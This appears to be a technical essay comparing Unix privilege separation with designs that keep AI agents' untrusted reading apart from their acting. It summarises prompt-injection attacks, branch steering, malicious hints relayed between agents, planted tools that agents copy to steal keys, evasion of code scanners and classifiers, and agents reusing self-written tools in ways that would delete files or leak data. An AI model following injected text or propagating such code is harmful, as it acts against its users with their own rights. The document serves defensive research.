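OpenSSH's server gives a client two minutes by default to log in. When the time runs out, the kernel interrupts the process with a signal, which immediately triggers a function called a signal handler. In the affected versions, the handler in the privileged process wrote a log message, which could involve allocating memory on Linux systems with the widely used GNU C library. If the signal arrived while the process was already rearranging its memory, the handler could corrupt that memory, and an attacker with very good timing could run code as root without logging in.

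Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to win this race on a 32-bit Linux machine, which took three to four hours. Getting root took six to eight hours on average, because Qualys also had to guess where the C library was in memory and guessed correctly only half the time. OpenBSD was not vulnerable, because its logging function is safe to call from a signal handler. The trusted computing base therefore included a detail of the C library that few people reading OpenSSH's own code would have noticed.

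OpenSSH's developers had fixed the original bug in 2006, but a change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed the fix, and the bug returned in release 8.5. Privilege separation assumes that the privileged code is small enough for people to get right. That code has to stay small through decades of maintenance, because every change to it, or to a library it uses, can undo an earlier audit.

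Release 9.8, which came out on the same day as Qualys' announcement, fixed the bug by moving the unsafe work out of the signal handler. It also split the server into separate programs. Previously, a single program, sshd, listened for connections, acted as the monitor and ran the worker. In 9.8, sshd only listens, and it starts a second program, sshd-session, for each connection. The listener is much smaller because it no longer contains the SSH protocol code. The developers had begun splitting the server before the flaw became public.

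Release 10.0, in April 2025, moved the code that communicates with users during login into a third program, sshd-auth. A forked worker starts with a copy of its parent's memory, which an attacker who captures the worker can read, whereas a process that loads a separate program gets fresh memory containing only that program's code and data. When sshd-auth exits after login, its code leaves memory.

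Splitting sshd into separate programs would not by itself have prevented the 2024 flaw, because the monitor in sshd-session still runs as root, and an unsafe signal handler there would be just as dangerous. The split does leave each program with less unneeded code, so programmers have less to check when they change it.

### What separation still contained

In all three cases, the kernel correctly enforced the boundary between the processes. The attacker either got the privileged side to misuse its rights or exploited a bug in the privileged side's code. Flaws on the unprivileged side had much milder consequences in the same years.

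After Chromium's developers had built the sandbox, but before they released the first public test version, they learned that their XML parser let a web page include content from other addresses, including files on the user's disk. When Barth and colleagues tried this, the renderer passed the requests on unchecked. The monitor blocked the requests for local files, as it did for any renderer showing web content, so the user's files stayed safe. It still fetched pages from other websites, because ordinary pages need such requests to load images. This is better evidence for the sandbox than a count of old flaws, since nobody had designed the monitor with this bug in mind.

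OpenSSH 9.1 introduced a memory error that a client could trigger before logging in. The developers fixed it in February 2023 and wrote in the release notes that they did not believe it was exploitable. They added that the error was in the unprivileged process, which runs in a chroot and, on most major platforms, also in a sandbox. In the server of the 1990s, the same code would have run as root.

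A week after regreSSHion, the security researcher Alexander Peslyak disclosed CVE-2024-6409, nearly the same mistake in versions of OpenSSH that Red Hat had modified. Both bugs involved an unsafe signal handler, but this one ran in the worker instead of the privileged process, so an attacker who won the race would have gained only the worker's rights. That was the main difference in severity between the two bugs, and Peslyak rated the immediate impact of CVE-2024-6409 lower because of it.

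Published flaws probably understate how often separation works, because a bug that gives an attacker root gets a name and news coverage, while one that leaves the attacker confined to an empty directory may get only a line in the release notes. The contained flaws show that the boundary can limit damage, but nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that got no further than a worker process.

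## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

OpenSMTPD's root process put a stranger's text into a shell command, and the shell ran part of it. An agent's model constantly reads strangers' text, any of which may change which tools the model calls. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a split much like OpenSSH's. A reader model with no tools processes the untrusted text, and a second model, the actor, has the tools but never sees that text.

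### An assistant made of two models

Willison's pattern also needs a controller, ordinary software that acts as the runtime. It calls both models, executes the actor's tool calls and stores the results under names. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller passes the user's request to the actor.
2. The actor calls the tool that fetches email and names the result $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
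3. The actor asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the reader.
4. The reader writes a summary. The controller stores it as $VAR2 and tells the actor only that the summary is finished.
5. The actor asks the controller to show the user a heading followed by $VAR2. The controller fills in the summary and displays it.

The names are opaque references, so the actor can pass them on but cannot see what they stand for. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, only the reader sees it, and the reader has no tool for deleting anything.

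In OpenSSH, the unprivileged worker runs the session and requests privileged operations from the monitor. Willison's pattern reverses this. The privileged side decides what happens next and the unprivileged side only responds to its requests, much as Chromium's monitor sends a website's icon to a renderer for decoding. An attacker who controls the reading agent therefore cannot request an action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a set of computer-checked proofs about agents, models the pattern the same way. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer.

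A corrupted answer can still harm the user. The reader's summary might include an image whose web address contains private data, and displaying the image would send that data to the attacker's server. Willison would therefore allow links and images only from approved sites. The summary might also persuade the user to copy private text and paste it into the attacker's website, and the split does not prevent this. Under this pattern, whatever the user types also counts as trusted input, so a stranger's text pasted into a request goes straight to the actor.

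Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets text from the reading agent into the acting agent's input would defeat the separation. He proposed it because the usual defense in 2023 was to ask the user to approve each risky action, and he expected users to start clicking OK on everything.

### Data and instructions in one text

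Unix designers could worry less about the channel, because bytes from a compromised OpenSSH worker cannot become instructions unless the monitor has a bug.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces many software flaws in conventional computers to the von Neumann architecture, in which programs and data share one memory. An attacker could supply data that the processor would run as code. Engineers then made some regions of memory non-executable, so that the processor would not run anything stored there. The parameterized queries that David C describes similarly prevent databases from running data as code.

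A language model has no equivalent of non-executable memory. The runtime can put markers around a stranger's text or add a warning that it is untrusted, but the model processes the markers and the warning like the rest of its input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

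In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A model first converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged but splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The word "delete" therefore has a different embedding in an email than in the user's request. The runtime labels which text is data, so an attacker cannot change the label by writing a fake marker.

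The researchers trained several small open models with and without the rotation. The versions without it had markers and a prompt that explained which part was data. On average, the rotation reduced successful injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The models had no training against injections, and adding it might improve these results. Still, the models with the rotation followed more than a quarter of the injections in the second test, whereas a processor blocks every attempt to run non-executable memory. A designer who wants a firm guarantee therefore has to control which text reaches the actor.

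### The right plan with the wrong value

Opaque references keep strangers' text away from the actor, but the actor still uses the values that the references stand for. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting. The actor asks the reader to find the address, then sends the document to whatever address the reader returns. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the reader to return a different address. The actor then becomes a confused deputy, because it acts for the attacker using the user's right to send documents.

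The attacker may not need an injection. *SPA* (2026) points out that a plan can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send money to a bank account that an attacker supplied. A false account number in an invoice would be enough, and a filter for suspicious instructions would not catch it.

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds checks on values. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the actor writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, based only on the user's request. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If the reader extracted an address from an email, the address counts as untrusted because the email does. Each tool has a rule. For example, the assistant might be allowed to fetch email at any time but send it only to trusted recipients,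 and the interpreter can ask the user about any other address. CaMeL's developers call the labels on values "capabilities", but the labels record a value's source and permitted readers, and are not references of the kind Hardy wanted. Somebody has to write and update the rules, and the developers admit that users may tire of approving exceptions.

An attacker can also exploit a plan's branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker changes what a web page shows so that the agent takes a harmful branch already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tested this on 101 tasks for agents that operate programs through the screen. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against agents with a plain Dual LLM split, so separating the models hardly helped. Limiting in advance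 what each branch could do reduced the rate to 0% and preserved 97% of the agent's performance on tasks without an attack.

### Letting only numbers and fixed choices across

Opaque references also stop the actor from making decisions that depend on what the text contains. An agent that fixes software, for example, cannot start until it learns which bug to fix, usually from a report that anyone can submit.

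Willison had allowed one exception. If the reader only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the actor. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, turned this exception into a general method, which they call type-directed privilege separation. The reader may send the actor four types of data:

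- integers, such as a rating or a line number
- floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part
- booleans, which are either true or false
- a choice from a finite list of strings that the developer wrote beforehand

A message can combine several of these or contain lists of them. The reader may not pass free text to the actor, although it can still store some behind an opaque reference. The argument for security is that numbers cannot express a command and that the attacker did not write any of the permitted strings. This argument does not depend on recognizing attacks or on how well the actor's model resists them.

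The argument is a little too strong for lists of integers. Computers store text as numbers, so a long enough list could spell out a sentence in character codes, which a language model might decode. An actor that expects line numbers has no obvious reason to decode them as text. Still, how much information the reader can pass to the actor depends on how many numbers it may send and how large they may be, as well as on their type.

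Jacob and colleagues place no limit on what the actor can send to the reader, since a captured reader has no control over actions. That is reasonable for protecting actions, but it can expose secrets. Dongol assumes that the attacker chooses the reader's answer and that the answer may depend on everything the reader received, including any secrets. If the actor later puts that answer into an outgoing email, it sends the secrets too.

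### Three separated agents

Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. They compared each with an ordinary agent that read the untrusted text directly.

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches the user's request and buys it. The attacker is a reviewer who plants an injection to drive buyers away from a competitor's product. In the separated version, the reader gives each review two integer scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The actor receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The researchers tested 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million real products. WebShop has no reviews, so they had a language model write them.

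The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. A malicious correspondent tries to make it reveal the user's other appointments. The reader sees the emails but not the calendar, and it returns a list of proposed one-hour slots from a fixed set. It stores the meeting's topic and any video link behind an opaque reference, which the controlling software copies into the calendar entry. The actor sees the calendar but not the emails. The test used 100 pairs of simulated people and put a secret code in every appointment so that the researchers could detect a leak.

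The bug-fixing agent had to repair real software projects in response to reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of 300 problems. The researchers removed requests for new features, which left 247 reports, and added an injection to each that told the agent to create an unrelated file. An attacker who could make the agent create files could add malicious code to the project.

### The bug-fixing agent's message

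The bug-fixing reader has the report and a read-only copy of the project, which it can search. Once it has located the bug, it sends a message with two fields: an integer that identifies a file and a list of line numbers.

The first field is an integer because a file name would be a string. The reader and the actor's software each list the project's files alphabetically, numbering them from 0, and the reader sends the file's number instead of its name. For example, it might send file 412 and lines 88 and 91.

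1. A small piece of ordinary Python code checks that the message has the right fields and types. It adds settings that the developer chose, such as the command that runs the project's tests and the maximum size of a change.
2. The actor's software starts a fresh copy of the project in a container, a type of sandbox, and looks up the name of file 412.
3. The actor reads the code around the two lines. If the developer allowed a margin of 10 lines, it concentrates on lines 78 to 101.
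4. The actor writes a change, runs the tests and revises the change if they fail.

The reader can also save search results and error messages as evidence, but only for people who audit the repair later, and the actor never receives them.

The margin is only an instruction in the actor's prompt. No software enforces it, because the actor performed better when it could also edit related files. The actor also reads the project's source files as ordinary text, so the design assumes that attackers can write bug reports but cannot put text into the code.

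### What the restriction costs

Jacob and colleagues measured utility, the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly, and the attack success rate.

| Agent | Utility, ordinary | Utility, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

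The zeros are expected from this design, since the injected text never reached an actor. The shopping and calendar agents also lost no utility, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly all the information their actors need.

The bug-fixing agent lost about seven in ten of its successful repairs. OpenSSH's split, by comparison, hardly slowed the server.

This is probably because a file and some line numbers show where the bug is but not what is wrong. A bug report may explain that a function should return an empty list instead of an error, but the actor has to infer this from code that may look sensible. Jacob and colleagues suggest that a message could also include the type of bug, but the one they tested contained only the location.

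The comparison in the table may also exaggerate how much separation reduces utility. The separated agent's utility seems to have been measured on reports that contained the injection, while the ordinary agent's was measured on clean ones. Some repairs may therefore have failed because the injection distracted the reading agent, not because the message was too short.

### False data of the right type

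A captured reader can send a false message that passes every type check, such as one that gives a terrible product the highest score or sends the actor to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent deception. Their example is an agent that trades stocks based on social media posts. An attacker could mislead it by posting many negative comments about a company.

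In the shopping agent, taking the median score limits the damage from a single false review, because one extreme score barely moves the median. An attacker who wrote most of a product's reviews could still control it. Jacob and colleagues think this is unlikely, but a new product may have only two or three reviews, so they also give the actor the number of reviews.

The privileged side of apt could have guarded against a false hash by calculating the hash itself. The shopping actor cannot check a review's score without reading the review. The bug-fixing actor can check more, because it can look at the code and run the tests.

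Type restrictions therefore work best when the worst permitted message is tolerable. A false time slot leads to an inconvenient meeting, but a false "yes" when the reader is asked whether an invoice is genuine could lead to a payment, even though a boolean is the smallest message the reader can send.

### Short hints instead of types

Some of the same researchers later tried to recover the lost utility by letting the reader send the actor a little text. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the reader sees everything the actor has done so far and may send it a short hint before each step. The reader only has to supply what the actor needs for its next action, not summarize the whole bug report. In the bug-fixing test, each hint was limited to 100 characters.

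The security of this design depends on the observation that attackers usually need a long text to manipulate recent models. A second model also checks each hint for injections, and the actor's prompt describes hints as untrusted background information.

On 232 bug reports, an ordinary agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed 97.0% of the injected instructions. A system with no channel between the reading and acting agents stopped every attack but fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. It cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

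Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used a model to write and refine malicious hints, and added instructions to the bug reports for the reader to copy those hints word for word. The reader copied them every time. The actor eventually carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded, so they attribute the earlier successes to chance. An attacker who can submit many reports can rely on chance, and Hu and colleagues accept that any success rate above zero is a security failure.

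Choosing one file out of 1,000 and one line out of 1,000 takes about 20 bits of information. A hint of 100 printable characters can hold up to about 660 bits, and the reader can send another at the next step. Twin Agent uses this extra capacity to recover the lost utility, but the capacity also invalidates the argument that no instruction can pass from the reader to the agent that acts.

### Two agents in OpenClaw

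*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested how much protection comes from separating the agents and how much from the format of the message. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people wrote emails to trick an assistant into sending unauthorized messages. In some scenarios, the assistant had to summarize two or ten emails. In the hardest, the attacker also wanted it to reveal budget figures.

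Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in the contest and gave them to a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini. The agent resisted 97.2% of them without any added defense. The researchers used the 649 that succeeded against this agent for the rest of the experiment.

In the full design, the reader has one tool, which stores a summary. The actor can retrieve the summary, store a result and send email. The summary is in JSON, a text format, with named fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The other two configurations each leave out one half of the design.

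| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defense | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, no structured output | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured output | 0 | 0% |

Most of the protection clearly came from separating the agents. If an injection succeeds against a single agent, it can make that agent use the email tool immediately, however the agent formats its summary. When the work is split between two agents, the one that reads the email doesn't have that tool, because the runtime leaves it off that agent's tool list. The runtime is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

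The benefit of adding structured output to the two agents is much less certain, because the evidence for it is only two attacks. Models also vary from run to run, so repeating the experiment could easily give a different count. If attacks truly succeeded 0.4% of the time, 649 attempts would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

The baseline is 100% because the test used only the 649 attacks that had already worked against the single agent, which had resisted the great majority. Some of the 649 may have succeeded by luck and might have failed on a second attempt without any defense, which would make every configuration look better than it is. Cheng and Tsao also convert their results into rates for all 22,899 emails, such as 0.009% for two agents without structured output. This assumes that every email the single agent resisted would also have failed against two agents.

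Unlike the messages in Jacob and colleagues' design, these summaries contain free text, and injected content got into 63.7% of them. A simple program looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but it recorded what it found without blocking it. So the actor received many contaminated summaries, but it did not act on them. Cheng and Tsao think summarizing removed the persuasive language that made the attacks work.

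That explanation is plausible for emails that people wrote to fool a single agent. The contestants had no reason to make their text survive a summary, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive one. Hu and colleagues' reader copied malicious hints every time, which is a reason to expect such attacks to do better. Cheng and Tsao also did not measure utility, so their experiment cannot show how much the split reduces it.

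### Dropping rights after reading

A designer can also have an agent read and act at different times, with different privileges. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent could start with all its tools and lose the dangerous ones when it opens a stranger's email. Similarly, most Postfix daemons drop root privileges before handling any request.

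Dongol proves that this works if the runtime revokes every tool that an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The attacker then learns nothing about the user's data that the same agent would not have revealed with a model that ignored injections. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

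The order in which an agent reads data and gives up tools matters as much as the order of steps in a setuid program. If the agent reads a stranger's email, then reads a secret, then gives up its email tool, an injection in the email can send the secret before the tool is gone. Revoking the tool before the agent reads the secret is not enough either, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data it needs and discarding it afterwards.

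The drawback is that the agent cannot reply to the email it has just read. The user could approve the reply, but Dongol shows that the approval has to cover the exact message. If it only permits the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data instead. Even when the approval covers the exact message, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

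Dongol's proofs cover agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, but not agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes.

### Tools chosen in advance

In both Jacob and colleagues' design and Cheng and Tsao's, the actor chooses its next call, but someone has to choose its tools beforehand. Cheng and Tsao could keep the email tool away from the reader because they knew it was the dangerous one. Jacob and colleagues designed their method for developers building one application, and they admit that finding a suitable set of messages can be difficult even then. The developer has to know what the actor will do before deciding which numbers and choices it will need.

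An agent that creates tools at run time does not fit this arrangement. Each new tool might need a message that the developer never defined, and somebody would have to decide which of the two agents may use the tool. The tool's code is also free text. If the reader writes the code after studying a stranger's web page, it cannot send the code to the actor through a channel that carries only numbers and fixed choices. The actor could write the code instead, but it would have to do so without reading the page.

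## Tools an agent writes for itself

Agents that write their own tools usually don't separate reading from acting. The model that reads the task also writes the code, and the runtime executes that code with whatever rights the agent has, then saves it in a library for later tasks.

### The loop

Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, introduced the usual form of this loop in 2023, storing the programs it wrote in a growing library. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents of this kind handle a task.

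1. The runtime searches the library for the tools whose descriptions are closest to the task. It measures closeness by comparing embeddings of the two texts.
2. The model reads the best few matches and either calls one of them or writes a new tool.
3. If the model has written a new tool, the runtime executes it.
4. The runtime stores the new tool with a description, so that later searches can find it.

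*Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, another paper from 2023, divided the work between two models. A more capable model wrote and tested a Python function for one type of problem, and a cheaper model used it on further problems of that type. This separated the tool's author from its user, but the purpose was to save money, not to limit either model's privileges.

Later agents run similar loops on people's own computers. Lin and colleagues compare two open-source examples, OpenClaw, which adds self-improvement to a more conventional agent, and Hermes, which is designed around it. Some experimental agents also rewrite their own program, and Lin and colleagues point out that such an agent can change any safety check inside that program. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's access checks had no privilege of their own. If the agent's account can write to the program's files, nothing outside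 the program protects those checks. An OpenSSH worker cannot edit the monitor this way because root owns the monitor's program file.

When an agent writes its own tools, several conditions that Unix privilege separation relied on no longer hold. One is that a program's author is separate from the running program. A stranger who sent mail to a Postfix server could exploit a bug in its source code but could not influence how Venema wrote it. If a stranger's text is in an agent's context while the agent writes a tool, that text can influence the code.

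Storing the tool also removes the fixed inventory of code, which in OpenSSH stayed correct until the next release.

Finally, a stored tool gets its rights without a review. An administrator must decide to set the setuid bit on each file, but a stored tool runs with the agent's rights whenever the agent calls it. The library search makes this worse because the runtime chooses which tools to offer the model by comparing only their descriptions, without checking their code.

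### A domain check that accepts the wrong domain

A self-written tool can cause harm even if no attacker influenced its code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a function that checks whether a web address belongs to a given domain. The agent writes a tool called check_domain_match, which tests whether the address's host name ends with the domain. For www.example.com and the domain example.com, the tool correctly returns true.

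In a later task, the user has a list of addresses and the domain each should belong to. The agent has to check them and decide where to redirect any that do not match. It reuses check_domain_match from its library. One address on the list is www.malicious_example.com. Because this ends in "example.com", the tool returns true, and the agent treats a stranger's site as part of example.com. A correct test would check that the host name either equals the domain or ends with a dot followed by the domain.

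The tool had this flaw from the start, but nothing depended on its answer until the second task, when the answer determined which sites to trust. The debugging code in Hardy's compiler was also harmless until the staff at Tymshare granted the license, but someone could have reviewed that decision. The agent's tool, by contrast, became part of a security check because its description resembled the new task.

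Shao and colleagues also describe a tool that unpacks archive files into a chosen folder. It works on ordinary archives but doesn't check the file names in an archive, so a malicious one can make it write outside the folder.

Sometimes a tool works as intended, but the agent reuses it for the wrong task. In one of the researchers' cases, an agent wrote a tool to make two directories identical, as the user wanted for a test system. The user later asked the agent to update one database file in a live system's settings directory. The agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the directory. A process allowed to write only to that one file could not have deleted the others.

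In another case, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records. The tool looked for a fixed list of obvious fields, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent reused it on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. File permissions would not have prevented this, because the agent was supposed to read the records and produce a new version.

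### How often new tools are unsafe

To measure how common such failures are, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different type of software vulnerability. The first task in a pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but involved a security risk. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely and, if not, whether the fault was in the tool or in how the agent used it.

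Across the eight models tested, the share of unsafe outcomes ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The average was 65.5%, or 131 of 200 runs. (The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model.) The tool itself was at fault in 69 of the unsafe runs, and the agent used a sound tool unsafely in the other 62. Even a perfect review of each tool's code would therefore have missed almost half of the problems.

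These rates come from tasks designed to expose vulnerabilities, so everyday rates are probably much lower. The gap between the best and worst models is only five pairs of tasks, which could be chance, and the model with the best score was also the judge. The agents' instructions also offered a reward for creating helpful tools. Most importantly, the experiment did not include agents that wrote new code for the second task. Such agents might have made the same mistakes, so the results show that self-written tools are often unsafe but not how much of the danger comes from reuse.

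Models can write vulnerable tools even when the tools are meant to improve safety. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether another agent's planned actions are dangerous. It stores these programs and combines them with later ones. Before auditing, an average of more than 20% of the new tools had vulnerabilities when the underlying model was DeepSeek or GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, the share reached 50% on tasks involving internet-connected devices.

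This figure is lower than the 34.5% of runs in which Shao and colleagues blamed the tool, but the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues counted vulnerable tools, whether or not anything went wrong, and did not choose tasks to provoke particular flaws. Both teams relied on a language model to find the vulnerabilities. The models that wrote the tools are fairly old, and newer ones may write safer code.

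A flaw matters more in a guardrail tool than in an ordinary one, because the rest of the system relies on the guardrail's result. Reuse adds to the problem, since one faulty check can affect many later decisions. In EVOLVE, the average rate of tool reuse was above 50%.

Yang and colleagues therefore had a separate auditing agent review new tools. The share of risky tools fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o. This is the best quantitative evidence that separating a tool's author from its reviewer helps. But the true improvement is smaller if the auditing agent and the model that scored the results overlook the same kinds of flaw. Even at 1.87%, a library of several hundred tools would contain a few risky ones.

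### Copying a stranger's code

An attacker can also try to influence what the agent writes. *EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone can get a self-evolving agent to store a harmful skill by talking to it. The tests covered three agents, including Voyager, and allowed up to four attempts per case. The attacks succeeded in 43.5% to 54.6% of cases, depending on the type of attack. The harmful skills mostly concerned things a model should refuse to help with, such as crime or abuse, so the danger is greatest where several people share one agent and its library.

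Wu and colleagues studied an attacker who never talks to the agent and knows nothing about its tasks. The attacker can only publish tools in a library from which the agent takes examples. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would copy the harmful part of a published tool into a tool of its own. To rule out the more usual risk, that the agent runs a published tool, they showed it the retrieved tools only as text, which it could read but not call.

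The researchers planted eight malicious tools in a library among 232 harmless ones. For the tasks, they selected 153 problems that involved programming tools, such as test runners, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. For each problem, the agent received the five closest matches from the library and had to write a reusable tool. The malicious code looked for passwords and keys and tried to send them to a server that the researchers ran on the same machine.

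All six models copied the harmful code into new tools, in between 20.3% of tasks (GPT-OSS and MiniMax) and 41.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Each model wrote 31 to 64 new malicious tools, and nearly all of these tools ran and contacted the server. When the planted tools contained nothing harmful and nothing meant to encourage copying, the models reproduced those tools' distinctive features in only 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks.

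The researchers had designed the planted code to encourage copying, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro also copied a plain malicious tool in 11.1% of tasks. It copied harmless features at a similar rate, 13.7%, so it seems to have treated the harmful code as one more part of the example. Programmers also copy from examples without understanding every line, but the agent does so with the user's rights and runs the result at once.

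The exact percentages depend on the setup. The agent had to write a tool for every problem, whereas a normal agent would often write none. On all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, including ones less related to the planted tools, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 25.8%. The six models did not include any of the leading closed models, which may behave differently. But the attack did not depend on one agent program. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the widely used coding agents OpenHands and Claude Code had rates similar to those of the simpler research agent.

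### After the originals are gone

On a Unix machine, an administrator who finds a malicious program can delete it and restore the files it changed. Wu and colleagues tested whether deleting the planted tools would clean an agent's library in the same way. They deleted all eight after an initial round of tasks, then ran five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with tools the agent had recently written.

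The infection persisted in three of the six models. The share of tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68% with Qwen3, rose slightly to 29.4% with Gemma 4, and stayed about the same with Devstral. It fell by half with GPT-OSS and almost to zero with MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the most at first, so a model's tendency to copy does not determine the outcome alone. Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from the study of epidemics:

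ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that the agent copies a malicious tool after retrieving it, q is how many times the agent retrieves the tool per round, and φ is the share of new tools that stay in the library. The result, ρ, is the average number of new malicious tools that each existing one produces per round. The infection should die out if ρ is below 1 and can spread if ρ is above 1.

| Model | c | q | φ | Predicted ρ | Final rate compared with initial rate |
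|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.97 times |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.19 times |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.92 times |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.02 times |

The formula explains why retrieval matters, but it predicts poorly. All six values are above 1, yet the infection clearly shrank in three models. The researchers had measured q by adding one malicious tool at a time to the original library, whereas in the real experiment tools competed for the five places in each search. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose tools that searches kept returning for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote specialized ones, and it retrieved none of its own malicious tools in 765 opportunities over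 the five rounds.

Security conflicts with the purpose of a tool library. A general-purpose tool fits more tasks, which makes it more useful but also gives any harmful code inside it more chances to spread.

Shao and colleagues recommend that operators keep a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself, along with earlier versions they can restore. After an attack like this one, the operator would have to restore a version from before the first copy, and would lose every useful tool the agent had written since.

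### Why blocklists and signatures miss the copy

A blocklist usually identifies a malicious tool by its name, but when the agent copies the harmful code, it saves the code in a new file under a name it chooses. Wu and colleagues tested a blocklist that named all the planted tools, and it flagged none of the 275 copies.

Digital signatures fail for a related reason. A signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. A library that accepts only signed submissions can keep out a stranger's tool, but a tool's signature does not cover a copy that the agent writes as a new file. Revoking the signature later does not affect that copy either.

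Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a defense checks only what the attacker submitted and which tools the agent calls by name, it cannot change the chance that the agent copies a planted tool already in its context, because it never checks what the agent writes. Such a defense can help only by keeping the planted tool out of the context.

This proof does not cover defenses that read the agent's new code, but the ones the researchers tried did not work well. The code scanner in the table looks for risky programming patterns. The two classifiers are language models trained to recognize unsafe content and prompt injections.

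| Detector | Malicious copies flagged | Harmless new tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 85% | 19% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the malicious code | 7% | 19% |
| Safety classifier | 2% | 7% |
| Injection classifier | 11% | 43% |

The timing of a check matters as well. One filter examined each new tool just before the runtime stored it, which kept every malicious copy out of the library and stopped the infection from spreading. But the agent had already run the tool to complete its task, and in 49 of the 153 tasks the harmful code had contacted the server before the filter examined it, so the filter did not prevent the theft. A setuid program has the same flaw if it drops root only after handling the dangerous input.

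A check can also miss the route that self-written tools take. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on the Hermes framework, and all 40 persisted through its self-improvement process. A security scanner in Hermes blocked only one of the 40 on that route. The two figures presumably come from separate measurements, since an attack that the scanner blocked should not have persisted. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would require the same check on every route into the library, whether a tool comes from a stranger or from the agent itself.

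### An instruction and a signed gate

Wu and colleagues propose two defenses. The first is a short addition to the agent's standing instructions, warning that retrieved code may be compromised and telling the agent to copy only what the task directly needs.

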